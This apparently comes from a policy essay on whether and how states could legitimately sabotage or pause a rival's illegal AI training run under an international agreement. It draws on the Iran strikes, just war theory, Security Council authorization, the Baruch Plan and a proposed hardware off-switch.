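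American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva in February 2026, with Grossi advising on verification. On 28 February, two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Iran told the IAEA of several attacks on the site of its Bushehr power station, and satellite images showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. In June the two sides signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi expected inspectors to return, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). By late November inspectors had returned only to Bushehr. Some fighting continued after the memorandum, and American aircraft struck an Iranian missile site on 17 November (JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026)).

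The Security Council has not been able to help either. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Council, for the first time in twenty years. In 2006 such a report led to sanctions that Russia and China voted for. This time both opposed the report, and action by the Council is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In October they voted against even putting the matter on the Council's agenda, but lost by eleven votes to two (Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*). The strikes let Iran's friends present it as the victim of an illegal attack, though they are surely not the only reason for the change, since Russia's relations with the West had also collapsed over Ukraine.

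In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. This does not mean the agency found that Iran is building a bomb. The agency acknowledged that the attacks had created an "unprecedented situation" and asked Iran to consider "incremental steps" towards inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

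Iran says inspectors can return to the damaged sites only after the war has permanently ended and the United States has met Iran's demands. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes. He also said Iran had built its underground sites because of American and Israeli threats (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)).

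Iranian diplomats claim that attackers could use inspectors' information to choose targets. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), a fiercely anti-Iranian editorial, replies that transparency is the best protection against attack, and that no clause in the NPT makes inspections depend on a political statement. The legal point is sound, and Grossi also insists that Iran cannot suspend its obligations. But years of inspections did not protect Natanz or Fordow, the two best-known enrichment sites, from attack. The parties to an AI agreement could forbid any attack on a site while inspectors have full access to it.

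### Sixteen earlier attacks

In 2007, after Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria and long before anyone bombed Natanz, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began studying whether attacks on nuclear programmes work. They collected every known attack since 1941, along with cases in which a government seriously considered attacking but decided not to. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) summarizes the results for general readers.

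Their analysis of the consequences covers sixteen attacks between 1942 and 2007 and compares wartime and peacetime raids. The wartime raids were less successful, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the important sites were. In 1991, for example, the coalition failed to destroy many Iraqi nuclear plants because it did not know they existed. The peacetime raids appear to have caused a modest delay.

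They also found that attacks worked best when the target was still far from a bomb, which is when the attacker has the weakest legal case. A would have the same problem with B's hall, because sabotage would be most effective when A had the least evidence of danger. An agreed limit could help a little, because the parties can set it low and treat an early run that exceeds it as a violation, even if the run looks harmless.

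The evidence for these findings is limited. By the study's count, only two of the attacks since 1941 took place in peacetime, and Israel carried out both. Governments also do not choose their targets at random. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, also by Fuhrmann and Kreps, found that states are more likely to attack a programme if they expect its owner to use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively. The prospect of retaliation or condemnation did not seem to deter them. The attacked programmes may therefore have differed from the rest in ways that also affected how they recovered.

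In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps used their results to predict that an attack on Iran was less likely than the news coverage suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a war directly. That had changed by June 2025, since the two countries had exchanged missiles and airstrikes in 2024. Fuhrmann and Kreps also thought an attack would probably fail, because Iran had spread its programme over many sites, might have undiscovered sites, and had the skilled people to rebuild quickly without foreign help.

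The first mattered less than expected, because the attackers reached all three working enrichment plants. The second has held up well, given the missing uranium and the plant at Isfahan. It is too early to judge the third, because Iran has the people to rebuild but has not visibly started.

### Causes that overlap

| | UN sanctions, 2006–2015 | Stuxnet | Strikes of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council authority | Yes, under Article 41 | None | None |
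| Damage | Economic only | About 1,000 centrifuges, by inference | Three enrichment plants destroyed or badly damaged |
| Estimated delay | No reliable estimate; enrichment expanded until the talks that led to the 2015 deal | From nothing to two years | From a few months to two years, or more for rebuilding |
| Inspections afterwards | Continued at declared sites; wider access stopped in 2006 and resumed under the deal | Continued | None at the bombed sites by November 2026 |

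The sanctions in this table ended in a deal that inspectors could verify, while the strikes ended in a dispute about where the uranium is. This doesn't establish that authorized pressure worked better, because Iran faced several kinds of pressure at once. Between 2009 and 2013 it was subject to UN sanctions, harsher American and European sanctions, Stuxnet and the murder of several scientists, while American diplomats were opening a secret channel through Oman. Iranians then elected a president who had promised to negotiate. These events are consistent both with the claim that sabotage gave the sanctions time to work and with the claim that the sanctions would have worked anyway.

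The strikes also came last, after Iran had enriched uranium to 60% and the IAEA had lost its cameras, and they were far more violent than Stuxnet. Iran might have shut out the inspectors after a bombing of that size even if the Security Council had ordered it.

Iran's responses to sanctions are partial evidence that shared backing makes some difference even when nobody uses force. Under the Council's sanctions, Iran kept admitting inspectors to its declared plants and eventually signed a deal. After 2018 the United States imposed heavy sanctions without the Council's support, and Iran responded by breaking the deal's limits and removing the cameras. But the United States was also breaking a promise in 2018, and Iran might have been just as angry if all fifteen members of the Council had broken it together.

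### Where AI differs from uranium

Iran's most important asset was a stock of uranium that inspectors could weigh and that a collapsed tunnel might bury. B's most important asset would be a file containing the unfinished model. Engineers regularly save this file during a long training run, and they can store copies in another city. If A disables the hall where the model is being trained, B can load the latest copy onto other chips and continue training. Inspectors could still look for missing uranium for decades, but they could not prove that B had deleted every copy of a model.

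Iran built its own centrifuges and could replace a thousand of them within months. If B had bought its 5,000 chips abroad and suppliers refused to sell it more, it might never replace them. But if B had dozens of other data centres, it could restart within days. How long sabotage delays an AI project therefore depends more on what hardware B has left and whether suppliers will sell to it than on how badly A damages the building.

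Iran's nuclear programme also belonged to the state, so anyone who attacked it was attacking the government that made the decisions. Private companies own much of the world's AI hardware, and their customers and shareholders live in many countries, perhaps including A. An attack on the hall could cut off a hospital's records or ruin a pension fund in A itself. Private ownership also gives A some gentler options. It can try to cut the company off from its lenders, customers and chip supplier long before considering a missile strike. B's government may also not know what the company is training, and might stop the run itself if A told it.

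Finally, enforcement against Iran was slow. The Council took ten months to impose the first sanctions after the IAEA's report, and more than nine years passed between the report and the deal. Only snapback, which takes thirty days, could be completed within a ten-week training run. A delay of six months, roughly what the American estimates imply for the strikes, would matter more in AI, where six months is a long time. But B's engineers would probably have better algorithms when they resumed, an advantage Iran's engineers lacked because the physics they faced stayed much the same.

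## Does authorization make sabotage more defensible?

If A disables the hall after a council vote, the damage to B's chips and the danger to the night staff are the same as if A had acted alone. Most people would still think better of the authorized operation, perhaps because a council could judge the facts better than A does, stop A from acting out of self-interest, or give other people a say in a decision that might harm them. A council that serves one of these purposes may not serve the others.

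### Better judgement

Suppose a council of 15 governments needs nine votes to authorize sabotage, and each government independently has a 70% chance of judging the hall correctly. If the hall houses no illegal run, a single government would wrongly conclude that it does 30% of the time, but the council would do so only about 1.5% of the time. If the hall does house an illegal run, a single government would miss it 30% of the time and the council 13% of the time. The council makes both mistakes less often, but it reduces false alarms much more.

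This works only if the governments err independently. If they share sources, as several did over Iraq, they are right or wrong together, and the chance of a false alarm returns to 30%. The vote then adds little to A's justification, although it may make A's ministers more confident.

A council can also approve a campaign without catching a mistake about a particular target. NATO's nineteen members agreed to bomb Yugoslavia in 1999, but on 7 May an American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. The allies' agreement on the campaign did nothing to verify that address. Approval by an AI council of "measures against illegal training in B" would likewise not verify the target, so the council also has to examine the evidence about the particular hall to be sabotaged.

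### Restraint on self-interest

If A's companies compete with B's, A gains from disabling the hall even if nothing prohibited is happening there. A council with nothing to gain would be more likely to notice that the evidence is weak.

In *The duty to prevent*, the American international lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter compares securing the legality of an intervention to getting a police warrant. The comparison works well in that the judge has no stake in the search and the police must give their reasons before they search. A would similarly have to tell the council that the hall contains 5,000 chips training a model, and could not switch to another reason later if the chips turned out to be running a bank's software. But a search warrant lets the police search a house, not destroy it. Its closest equivalent in an AI agreement is a challenge inspection, so sabotage should require stronger evidence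 than a warrant does.

Authorization offers less protection when the council is biased. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council starts with the United States and China, which distrust each other enough to check many of each other's claims. However, both would benefit if a third country lost several thousand chips, and requiring both to agree does not correct for that shared interest. Adding members that have no large AI industry and buy chips from several suppliers would help.

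### A say for those affected

Sabotage could harm the hall's staff and the bank's customers. If Scher and colleagues are right about ASI, leaving the hall alone could harm everyone else too. A council of the United States and China would leave more than six billion people without a representative, and the Security Council has no permanent member from Africa or Latin America.

An unrepresentative body may still be right. Three honest engineers from a small neutral country might assess a data hall better than any council of diplomats, but nobody chose them to decide what risks the world should run. They should report what the chips are doing, and a broader body should decide how to respond.

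Article XII does not guarantee B the right to see the main evidence, respond to it, or receive compensation if A was wrong. It could guarantee these rights without giving B a veto, which would prevent anyone from enforcing the limit against B.

Ordinary people seem to care about consent for its own sake. Dill, Myers and Schubiger (2026), in *A Matter of Principle*, asked 3,360 Americans to assess ten versions of an American operation to rescue a minority in a fictional country from its government. Support depended about as much on whether the minority wanted the operation as on its chance of success. The minority's wishes mattered even when respondents read that the operation was likely to be costless.

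If A says it is sabotaging B to save B's people from extinction, one objection is that they may not want its help. But A would also be protecting its own people, and nobody needs a neighbour's consent to put out a fire that is about to spread. The objection is therefore strongest if A is in little danger itself and claims to act mainly for B's benefit.

### What a vote cannot justify

Just war theory has long treated proper authority as only one condition for using force, alongside others such as a just cause, a right intention, last resort, proportionality and a reasonable chance of success. In *Preventive Wars and Just War Principles*, Lango therefore asks whether preventive action that the Security Council has authorized could satisfy such principles.

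A just cause is the hardest condition to meet, because nobody in the hall has attacked anyone. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane answered this objection in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), arguing that people can do wrong by imposing a terrible risk on others, just as conspirators do wrong before they carry out their plan. This argument applies quite well to an agreed limit. If B promised to stay within a training limit because all the parties considered exceeding it too dangerous, B has already wronged them by exceeding it. If B never signed, A has to show that the risk itself is wrongful, and B's engineers may sincerely believe that their system is safe.

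The philosopher Steven Lee's *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005) disputes Buchanan and Keohane's conclusion. Even when sabotage enforces an agreed limit, it may endanger innocent people, because B's government may have broken its promise without telling the people who clean the hall at night. Their innocence is a reason to prefer a cyber operation to a bomb, regardless of who authorized the attack.

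The legal philosopher David Luban made a different objection in *Preventive War* (2004), based on what would happen if every state were permitted to attack preventively. Two rivals that distrusted each other could each see the other's weapons programme as a reason to attack, and each would know that the other might attack first. Governments would also make mistakes and favour themselves. Luban allowed a narrow exception for attacks on rogue states, meaning those with a militaristic outlook, a violent ideology, a record of violence and a growing ability to do harm. A software company in B would not fit that description.

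Requiring Council approval answers much of Luban's objection, because A and B could no longer each authorize themselves. Article XII does not answer it, since every party may still act on its own evidence. The training ceiling reduces the number of possible targets, but two rivals could still each claim to have found an illegal training run in the other's territory.

### Penalties for both sides

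Buchanan and Keohane wanted to protect weak countries from unjustified attacks while still allowing action against grave dangers. They thought preventive force could be justified only under rules that held both its supporters and its opponents accountable for what they said.

Under their proposal, A would first sign a contract with a diverse group of states. It would then present its evidence to the Security Council and agree in advance to a review by an impartial body. The Council would vote without a veto, so B's patron could not block the operation alone. Afterwards, the reviewers would check whether each side had told the truth and whether A's force was proportionate. A would face penalties if its action was unjustified, while the states that had opposed it could face penalties if A was right. If the Council refused permission, A could take its case to a coalition of democratic states,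 which would have its own checks before and after the operation.

| | Buchanan and Keohane | Article XII of the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments beforehand | A contract with a diverse group of states | The AI agreement itself |
| Evidence | A presents it to the Security Council before acting | A judges whether it is credible and need not show it to anyone first |
| Vote | Required, with no veto | None required |
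| Review | An impartial body | The Executive Council, initially the United States and China |
| Penalties | For unjustified action, and for unjustified opposition | For unjustified action only |
| If the Council refuses | A can go to a coalition of democracies | A can act anyway |

The difference matters most in the review. Suppose A gains 10 by disabling an innocent rival's hall and loses 50 if penalized. The penalty deters A only if A sees more than a 20% chance that the reviewers will condemn it. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China can each block a finding against themselves, so for them the chance is zero. An impartial reviewer would at least make the penalty possible, though someone would still have to enforce it.

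Penalizing opponents is the proposal's most unusual feature. At present, a government can vote no to protect a friend and face no penalty if the danger turns out to be real. But reviewers would find it hard to apply this fairly to AI. If the council refuses A's request and the run ends harmlessly, the warning may have been wrong, or the world may have been lucky. If the run kills everyone, no one will be left to penalize. And a state that honestly estimated a 40% chance of an illegal run did not lie, even if inspectors later find one. Reviewers should therefore penalize states for making false statements or hiding evidence, not for estimates that turned out badly.

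They also need evidence to examine. A bomb may destroy the records of what the hall was doing, while a cyber operation that pauses the run might preserve them. An agreement could reasonably include a presumption that an attack was unjustified if the attacker destroyed evidence it could practically have saved.

The fallback coalition is less attractive for AI. A could ask two bodies and would need only one to agree. If each had an independent 1.5% chance of approving an attack on an innocent hall, the combined chance would be about 3%, and higher if the coalition were made up of A's friends. A coalition of democracies would also exclude China, which would have to take part for any limit to work. China would have little reason to accept inspections if its rivals could meet without it and authorize an attack on its data centres.

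Banta (2018) ranks Buchanan and Keohane's proposal and a separate one by Michael Doyle among the most sophisticated of their kind. Both proposals were meant to give equal weight to the lives of people in every country. In a later article, *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane examined the Security Council's legitimacy and proposed that states could authorize intervention in their territory in advance. B would have more say under such an arrangement if it had chosen the states that could act against it, but it would be very unlikely to choose A.

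### The duty to prevent

Feinstein and Slaughter (2004), in *A Duty to Prevent*, argued for a broader rule, that states have a collective duty to stop governments without internal checks on their power from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. They said states should act early, mostly without force, and consider who wants the weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

Under their order of authorities, A would go first to the Security Council, then to the regional organization most affected by the threat, and then to another regional body, such as NATO. It could act alone or with a few willing allies only after trying all of these in good faith. A ten-week run leaves time for at least the first two steps. But if A decides for itself whether it has tried in good faith, it can treat the list as a formality.

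The focus on rulers doesn't suit AI well. Feinstein and Slaughter complained that the NPT treats North Korea as if it were Norway. The owner's character matters a great deal when a weapon is dangerous only if its owner decides to use it. But if the danger is that engineers lose control of a system, an accident in Norway would be as deadly as one in North Korea, and the rule should treat the two countries alike.

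Feinstein and Slaughter also said that their duty applied to North Korea but not to China, because the duty had to be practical. That may be sensible advice about when to use force, but it weakens the claim that states have a moral duty. The same exception in AI would exempt China, one of the two countries where most frontier work takes place.

Gareth Evans, who had co-chaired the commission behind the "responsibility to protect" people from atrocities, was uneasy about this extension of the idea, as the title of *Uneasy Bedfellows* (2004) indicates. He said in it that he had very much wanted to find nothing to object to.

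### Five questions for the Security Council

After the invasion of Iraq, Kofi Annan asked a panel of sixteen former officials and diplomats how the UN should respond to new threats. In its December 2004 report, the panel rejected rewriting or reinterpreting the rule on self-defence as unnecessary (*Jus Ad Bellum in the Age of WMD Proliferation*, 2008). It said that a state with good evidence for preventive action should take that evidence to the Security Council, and it advised the Council to consider five criteria.

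| Criterion | Question | The hall in B |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of threat | Is the danger clear and grave enough to justify force? | Grave if the run could produce ASI, but the probability is unclear |
| Proper purpose | Is the main purpose to stop the threat? | Doubtful if A would gain commercially |
| Last resort | Is there good reason to think milder measures will fail? | Not while inspectors could still get in |
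| Proportional means | Is this the least force that would work? | A pause in the run comes before a bomb |
| Balance of consequences | Is success reasonably likely, and would inaction be worse? | Doubtful if B could soon restart elsewhere |

Article XII includes versions of most of these criteria, but it does not expressly require a reasonable chance of success. A could therefore bomb the hall even if B had probably copied the unfinished model elsewhere. A's lawyers might say that a useless attack can't be "necessary", but it would be better to make a reasonable chance of success an explicit requirement.

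The panel also wrote its criteria for the Security Council to apply, while Article XII leaves that to the state that wants to act. Ministers who already intend to disable the hall can easily tell themselves that sabotage is the last resort. Annan asked the Security Council to adopt the criteria in 2005, but it never did, and world leaders left them out of their agreement at that year's UN summit. The American government did not want criteria to restrict its choices, and some poorer countries feared that the criteria would make intervention easier.

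### Kosovo: illegal but legitimate

The best-known argument for acting without authorization comes from Kosovo. In 2000, an independent commission co-chaired by the South African judge Richard Goldstone judged NATO's bombing illegal but legitimate. It considered the bombing legitimate mainly because diplomatic options had run out and the campaign had freed most of Kosovo's population from oppression.

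Other governments largely accepted this at the time. When Russia asked the Security Council to condemn the bombing, only three of the fifteen members voted in favour. *Social Cues* (Chu 2025) points out that several non-Western members declined to condemn it.

Annan had described the dilemma with a question about Rwanda, which Chu quotes. If a group of states had been ready to stop the genocide in 1994 but could not get prompt approval, should they have stood aside? Annan also asked whether interventions like the one in Kosovo would set dangerous precedents. Most people would say that they would, but also that the states should not have stood aside in Rwanda. A council's refusal cannot be final if it would let hundreds of thousands of people die.

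A might say the same about the hall if B's patron blocked a vote. But in Kosovo the harm was already visible. Refugees were crossing the border, and foreign observers had seen the bodies of murdered civilians. A would not have that kind of evidence, because the harm from an AI training run would lie in the future, and experts might disagree about whether it would happen. Governments would have to trust A's forecast, so a refusal by an honest council should weigh more heavily than a refusal did in 1999.

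The precedent also had a downside, because Russia cited Kosovo when it recognized two breakaway regions of Georgia in 2008 and when it annexed Crimea in 2014. Those cases differed greatly from Kosovo, but a rough resemblance is enough for a state that wants an excuse. If A sabotages the hall without approval and most governments praise it, B may cite that praise to justify attacking one of A's data centres.

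### Why approval persuades people

Governments have practical reasons to want approval, whatever its moral value. Allies may refuse to help with an operation that their voters consider illegitimate. An endorsement can signal to the public that the mission is more likely to succeed, that other people will see it as legitimate, and that other countries will share the costs (Oxford University Press, 2019).

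The political scientist Erik Voeten described the Security Council in 2005 as a pact among elites. On this account, which Chu summarizes in a 2023 draft of *Social Cues*, the Council's approval matters because the great powers sit on it. If they accept an operation, other governments can expect it not to start a great-power war. Approval reassures people but doesn't prove that the operation is just, and the members may have traded favours to reach it.

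Alexander Thompson, another political scientist, emphasized the information that Security Council approval gives outsiders. The Council's members have different interests, so if they agree to an operation, outsiders can infer that it serves more than one country's ambitions. A state that submits to the Council also accepts delay and limits on what it can do, and a government with something to hide would be less willing to accept them.

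To test the effect of approval, researchers have described the same operation to different people and varied which organizations support it. In *Let's Get a Second Opinion* (2011), Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues asked Americans about an imaginary intervention in East Timor. Chu ran similar experiments on humanitarian interventions by the United States.

| Respondents | What varied | Change in support |
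|---|---|---|
| Americans, by telephone (Grieco and colleagues) | Joint approval by NATO and the Security Council | About 24 to 27 percentage points higher |
| 1,000 Americans (Chu) | Both approve instead of both opposing | About 30 points higher |
| 7,852 people in Japan (Chu) | Only the Security Council approves, instead of neither | About 7 points higher |
| The same Japanese surveys (Chu) | Only NATO approves, instead of neither | About 16 points higher |
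| 1,839 Egyptians (Chu) | The Arab League approves | Nearly 6 points higher |

Grieco and colleagues varied both endorsements together, so we can't tell from the American results how much of the effect came from the Security Council. In Japan, adding the Security Council's approval to NATO's made no significant difference. In Egypt, neither NATO's approval nor the Security Council's had a significant effect.

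The law does not seem to be the main reason, because the Security Council did not matter more than NATO, which cannot authorize such a war. Chu tested this more directly in a study of about 760 Americans by telling some of them that the operation would be legal only with the Security Council's authorization. This information lowered support by about 8 points when both organizations opposed the operation, but made no significant difference once NATO approved. The law therefore seems to matter to people mostly when they have no other endorsement to rely on.

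The evidence that endorsements work by providing information is mixed. Grieco and colleagues found that an endorsement raised support among people who lacked confidence in the president, as expected if they wanted a second opinion. It also raised support among people who valued the organization. However, Chu's draft cites experiments by Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz, among others, as confirming that institutions can change opinions but casting doubt on whether they do so by changing beliefs about a war's merits.

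Burden-sharing is not the whole explanation either, because Chu found that NATO's approval raised support even when he kept it from changing people's estimates of costs and benefits. It mattered most to people who associated NATO with liberal democracies and felt close to its members. He concludes that people mainly want to know whether countries like their own approve.

Experts and politicians might care more about the law than the public does. Busby, Kafura and colleagues studied this question in *Multilateralism and the Use of Force* (2020) because there was little earlier research on the people who make or shape foreign policy. Chu asked 103 British members of parliament to choose between an intervention approved only by NATO and one approved only by the Security Council. 47% chose NATO, 21% chose the Security Council, and the rest did not know. Because this was a survey question and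 not an experiment, it does not show why more of them chose NATO.

If Thompson's explanation is right, China's approval of an American operation under an AI agreement should impress Americans because China is a rival with no wish to do the United States favours, whereas if Chu's is right, they may largely ignore it and care more about what Britain or Japan thinks. Researchers could test this by asking Americans about sabotage approved by a US–Chinese council and about the same sabotage approved by a council of allies.

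Support may also depend on where people live. Peace Research Center Prague's *How do military alliances shape support for military interventions globally?* describes an experiment in the United States, Britain, Russia, China, India and Brazil. A formal alliance made people more willing to send troops to stop an invasion, but the effect was weaker outside NATO. A promise to enforce an AI treaty might likewise persuade A's voters more than people in the countries A most needs to convince.

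Stopping an invasion or a massacre is also quite different from disabling a data centre. Scher and colleagues mention that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus and strong public support, but someone could sign that statement and still object to bombing a data centre.

High public support would not show that the sabotage was right. If NATO's approval persuades people mostly because they like its members, it will persuade them just as well when NATO is wrong.

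### Sabotage that nobody admits

All this assumes people know who acted and why. Covert sabotage loses much of the benefit of authorization, though not necessarily all of it.

Secrecy does the least harm to the judgement of facts, because A could show its evidence privately to a few officials from countries with different interests, and they could still catch a mistake. American law already requires a similar check at home. The president must approve a covert action in writing and normally inform the intelligence committees of Congress, whose members can ask awkward questions but cannot publicly discuss what they hear. Foreign officials who did not depend on A's intelligence service would be a better check, though each additional person told increases the risk of a leak.

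Secrecy does more to weaken the restraint on self-interest. If B thinks its cooling system failed on its own, nobody will ask A to justify the sabotage. A could disable a commercial rival and keep quiet. The Executive Council cannot review an operation it does not know about, so Article XII's penalties would depend on A reporting itself.

Those affected have no say. B cannot answer evidence it has never seen, and a bank that lost its records cannot claim compensation from an unknown attacker. Other governments also learn nothing about A's restraint, so they do not get the reassurance that Voeten and Thompson describe.

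A secret operation may have advantages, especially if publicity would force B to retaliate, and some delay in explaining it could be justified. But Article XII sets no deadline for the explanation, and sixteen years after researchers discovered Stuxnet, no government has officially admitted responsibility for it.

An agreement could allow secrecy for a limited time. Before acting, A would give the agreement's technical body a sealed file with its evidence, its target and the conditions under which it would stop. A small panel from several countries would read the file before the sabotage if time allowed, or within a few days afterward if not. After ninety days, the body would publish everything except details that could identify a source. A could not change its stated reasons in the meantime, and B could seek compensation after publication. Publication would have to be automatic, because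 if it needed the Executive Council's consent, the United States or China could keep its own file sealed forever.

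## Enforcing a limit against the United States or China

Suppose the hall is in China and State A is the United States. American analysts believe that an illegal training run is under way there, and China says the hall serves banks. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), most of the world's AI chips are in American data centres, so a Chinese accusation against an American hall is at least as likely. In either case, the accused state helps to run the institutions that are supposed to judge it.

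### When a council member is the suspect

In the Security Council, China can veto any resolution that authorizes force against it. The United States could then go to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Since 1950, the Assembly has claimed that it may recommend collective action when a veto blocks the Council. After Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Assembly deplored the invasion by 141 votes to 5, but Russia continued the war. A similar vote over the hall might help the United States find partners for sanctions, but it would not oblige China to do anything, and most lawyers doubt that it could make an attack lawful.

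The draft by Scher and colleagues gives China a veto at nearly every stage. As one of the Executive Council's two members, China can refuse a challenge inspection of the hall, block a finding that it broke the rules, and overrule the Technical Body. The United States could not dilute China's vote by adding members to the Council, because amendments also need China's consent.

The obvious fix, barring members from voting on their own cases, makes sense only in a larger council. In a council of two, the accuser would be the only voter, so any American accusation against China would become a finding as soon as the United States voted for it. In the fifteen-member version on the book's website, fourteen governments could still vote if China stood aside.

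With the Council deadlocked, Article XII still lets the United States sabotage the hall on its own evidence, and it gives China the same right against American halls. Enforcement between the two therefore looks a lot like MAIM, since each country judges the other's compliance for itself.

The agreement would still improve on MAIM in one respect, because each government would know much more about the other. Both would receive the Technical Body's information and approve each other's larger permitted training runs, and they could place auditors inside the organizations that worried them most. Neither country could deliberately hide its facilities from the other's satellites. These measures would make a false alarm less likely, but would not produce a judgement that both governments accepted.

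China also can't veto an American decision to stop complying. Great powers have usually enforced arms treaties against each other by ceasing to comply themselves. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned. After five years of argument, the United States withdrew in 2019 and began developing similar missiles. It did not sabotage any of Russia's missiles. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might one day face a similar choice, between the risk that a secret project builds ASI and the risk of abandoning the agreement to build it themselves. A threat to withdraw is more believable than a threat to fire missiles at Chinese territory, but withdrawing brings back the race that the agreement was meant to end.

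Barnett is more hopeful about enforcement. He argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI companies would probably be worried enough to act against violators. That is plausible if the violator is a middle-sized country, but an American president could be terrified of ASI and still be more afraid of bombing China.

### No veto for violators: the Baruch Plan

The United States tried to solve this problem for atomic weapons in 1946. On 14 June the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a bomb, and license and inspect the rest. Violators would face swift and certain punishment. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," Baruch told the commission. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making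 bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then discuss inspection, and the veto would stay.

The Soviet government had understandable reasons to refuse Baruch's version. It would have had to open its territory and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. Most UN members at the time usually voted with Washington, so without a veto the Soviet Union could expect to lose any dispute over a violation. And since only the United States had atomic weapons, it would in practice have carried out any punishment. Stalin had less respectable reasons too. He wanted a bomb, and foreign inspectors would have seen how weak the country was after the war. He might have rejected any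 plan with serious inspections.

On 30 December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

Dean Acheson, the American undersecretary of state, had overseen an earlier version of the plan that relied on warning instead of punishment. It would have spread the authority's plants among several countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, everyone would know at once and the others would still have theirs. Acheson thought the punishment clause was a mistake and added nothing, because states would decide whether to go to war over a serious violation regardless of what the text said about vetoes. The commission came close to admitting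 this in its report, which said that a violation might be grave enough to give rise to the right of self-defence under Article 51. So even the plan that abolished the veto ended up relying on states' right to defend themselves, which is the starting point of Article XII.

Some of the Soviet objections would apply to an AI agreement. A ceiling on training would bind both countries from the first day, which is fairer than Baruch's timetable, but each would keep the models and chips it already had. If the United States were ahead on that day, the ceiling would preserve its lead, and China could reasonably object. But nobody in 1946 thought that an atomic bomb might escape the control of the country that built it. If Chinese leaders came to fear their own training runs as well as American ones, they would have a reason to accept inspection, which Stalin did not have.

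### North Korea and the expert panel

Great powers find it easier to agree on enforcement against a third country, at least for a while. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. Five days later, the Security Council imposed sanctions in Resolution 1718, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty. The Council tightened the sanctions repeatedly over the next eleven years, each time with Russian and Chinese votes. By the end of 2017, North Korea could not legally export coal or import more than 500,000 barrels of refined oil a year, but it kept building weapons.

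The agreement between the powers then broke down. In May 2022 Russia and China vetoed new sanctions after a series of North Korean missile tests. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's panel of experts, which had reported on breaches of the sanctions since 2009. Thirteen members voted to keep the panel, and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April.

Russia said that the sanctions were outdated and should have an expiry date. It also had a more immediate motive. According to the United States and South Korea, it was buying North Korean shells and missiles for the war in Ukraine. The sanctions forbid such purchases, and the panel was investigating them. Eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, have since set up their own monitoring team without a UN mandate.

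The sanctions are still in force because they have no end date and Russia could not repeal them alone. The panel was vulnerable because it needed a new vote every year. The drafters of an AI agreement should give inspectors a mandate that continues until the members vote to end it. Permission to use force should instead lapse unless the members renew it, for the reasons the dispute over Iraq made clear.

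Better voting rules can't prevent a great power from changing its mind about a violator that has become useful to it. That could easily happen with AI. Chinese companies already rent computing power in data centres abroad, and in November 2026 the American government moved to restrict this, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If a suspected data centre were in a third country and its best customer was Chinese or American, one of the two Council members would have a reason to protect it.

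### An off-switch agreed in advance

Countries could avoid a veto by consenting to enforcement before anyone knows which of them will be suspected of a violation. Under a joint off-switch, every large data centre would contain a mechanism that lets outsiders stop its chips. If China were later the suspect, it would have agreed to this years earlier, when it expected to use the mechanism against American data centres as well.

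*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes hardware that blocks or halts computing jobs that fail an authentication check, and suggests it could help verify international agreements. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" combining legal rules with limits built into chips, such as a ceiling on computation or on how fast chips can exchange data. None of this is ready. The Singapore paper calls the engineering the main barrier, and Barnett writes that monitoring hardware must get beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states.

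A working switch would also need a rule about who may press it. Barnett and Scher suggest that a treaty could impose the same duties on every state, but equal duties can still lead to deadlock. If the United States and China must press the switch together, China can protect its own hall by refusing. Letting either press it alone would remove the deadlock, but each government could then shut down much of the other's AI industry during a crisis.

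The two governments could reduce the temptation to use the switch by requiring whoever orders a pause to shut down an equal number of its own chips for the same period, say 72 hours. If the United States would lose as much from its own downtime as it would gain from China's, it would have no commercial reason to order a pause, though it would still order one if it truly feared the training run. Three days would be enough for inspectors to get in if China let them, and the agreement could extend the pause automatically if China refused. If the hall does serve banks, a pause would do far less harm than bombing the building.

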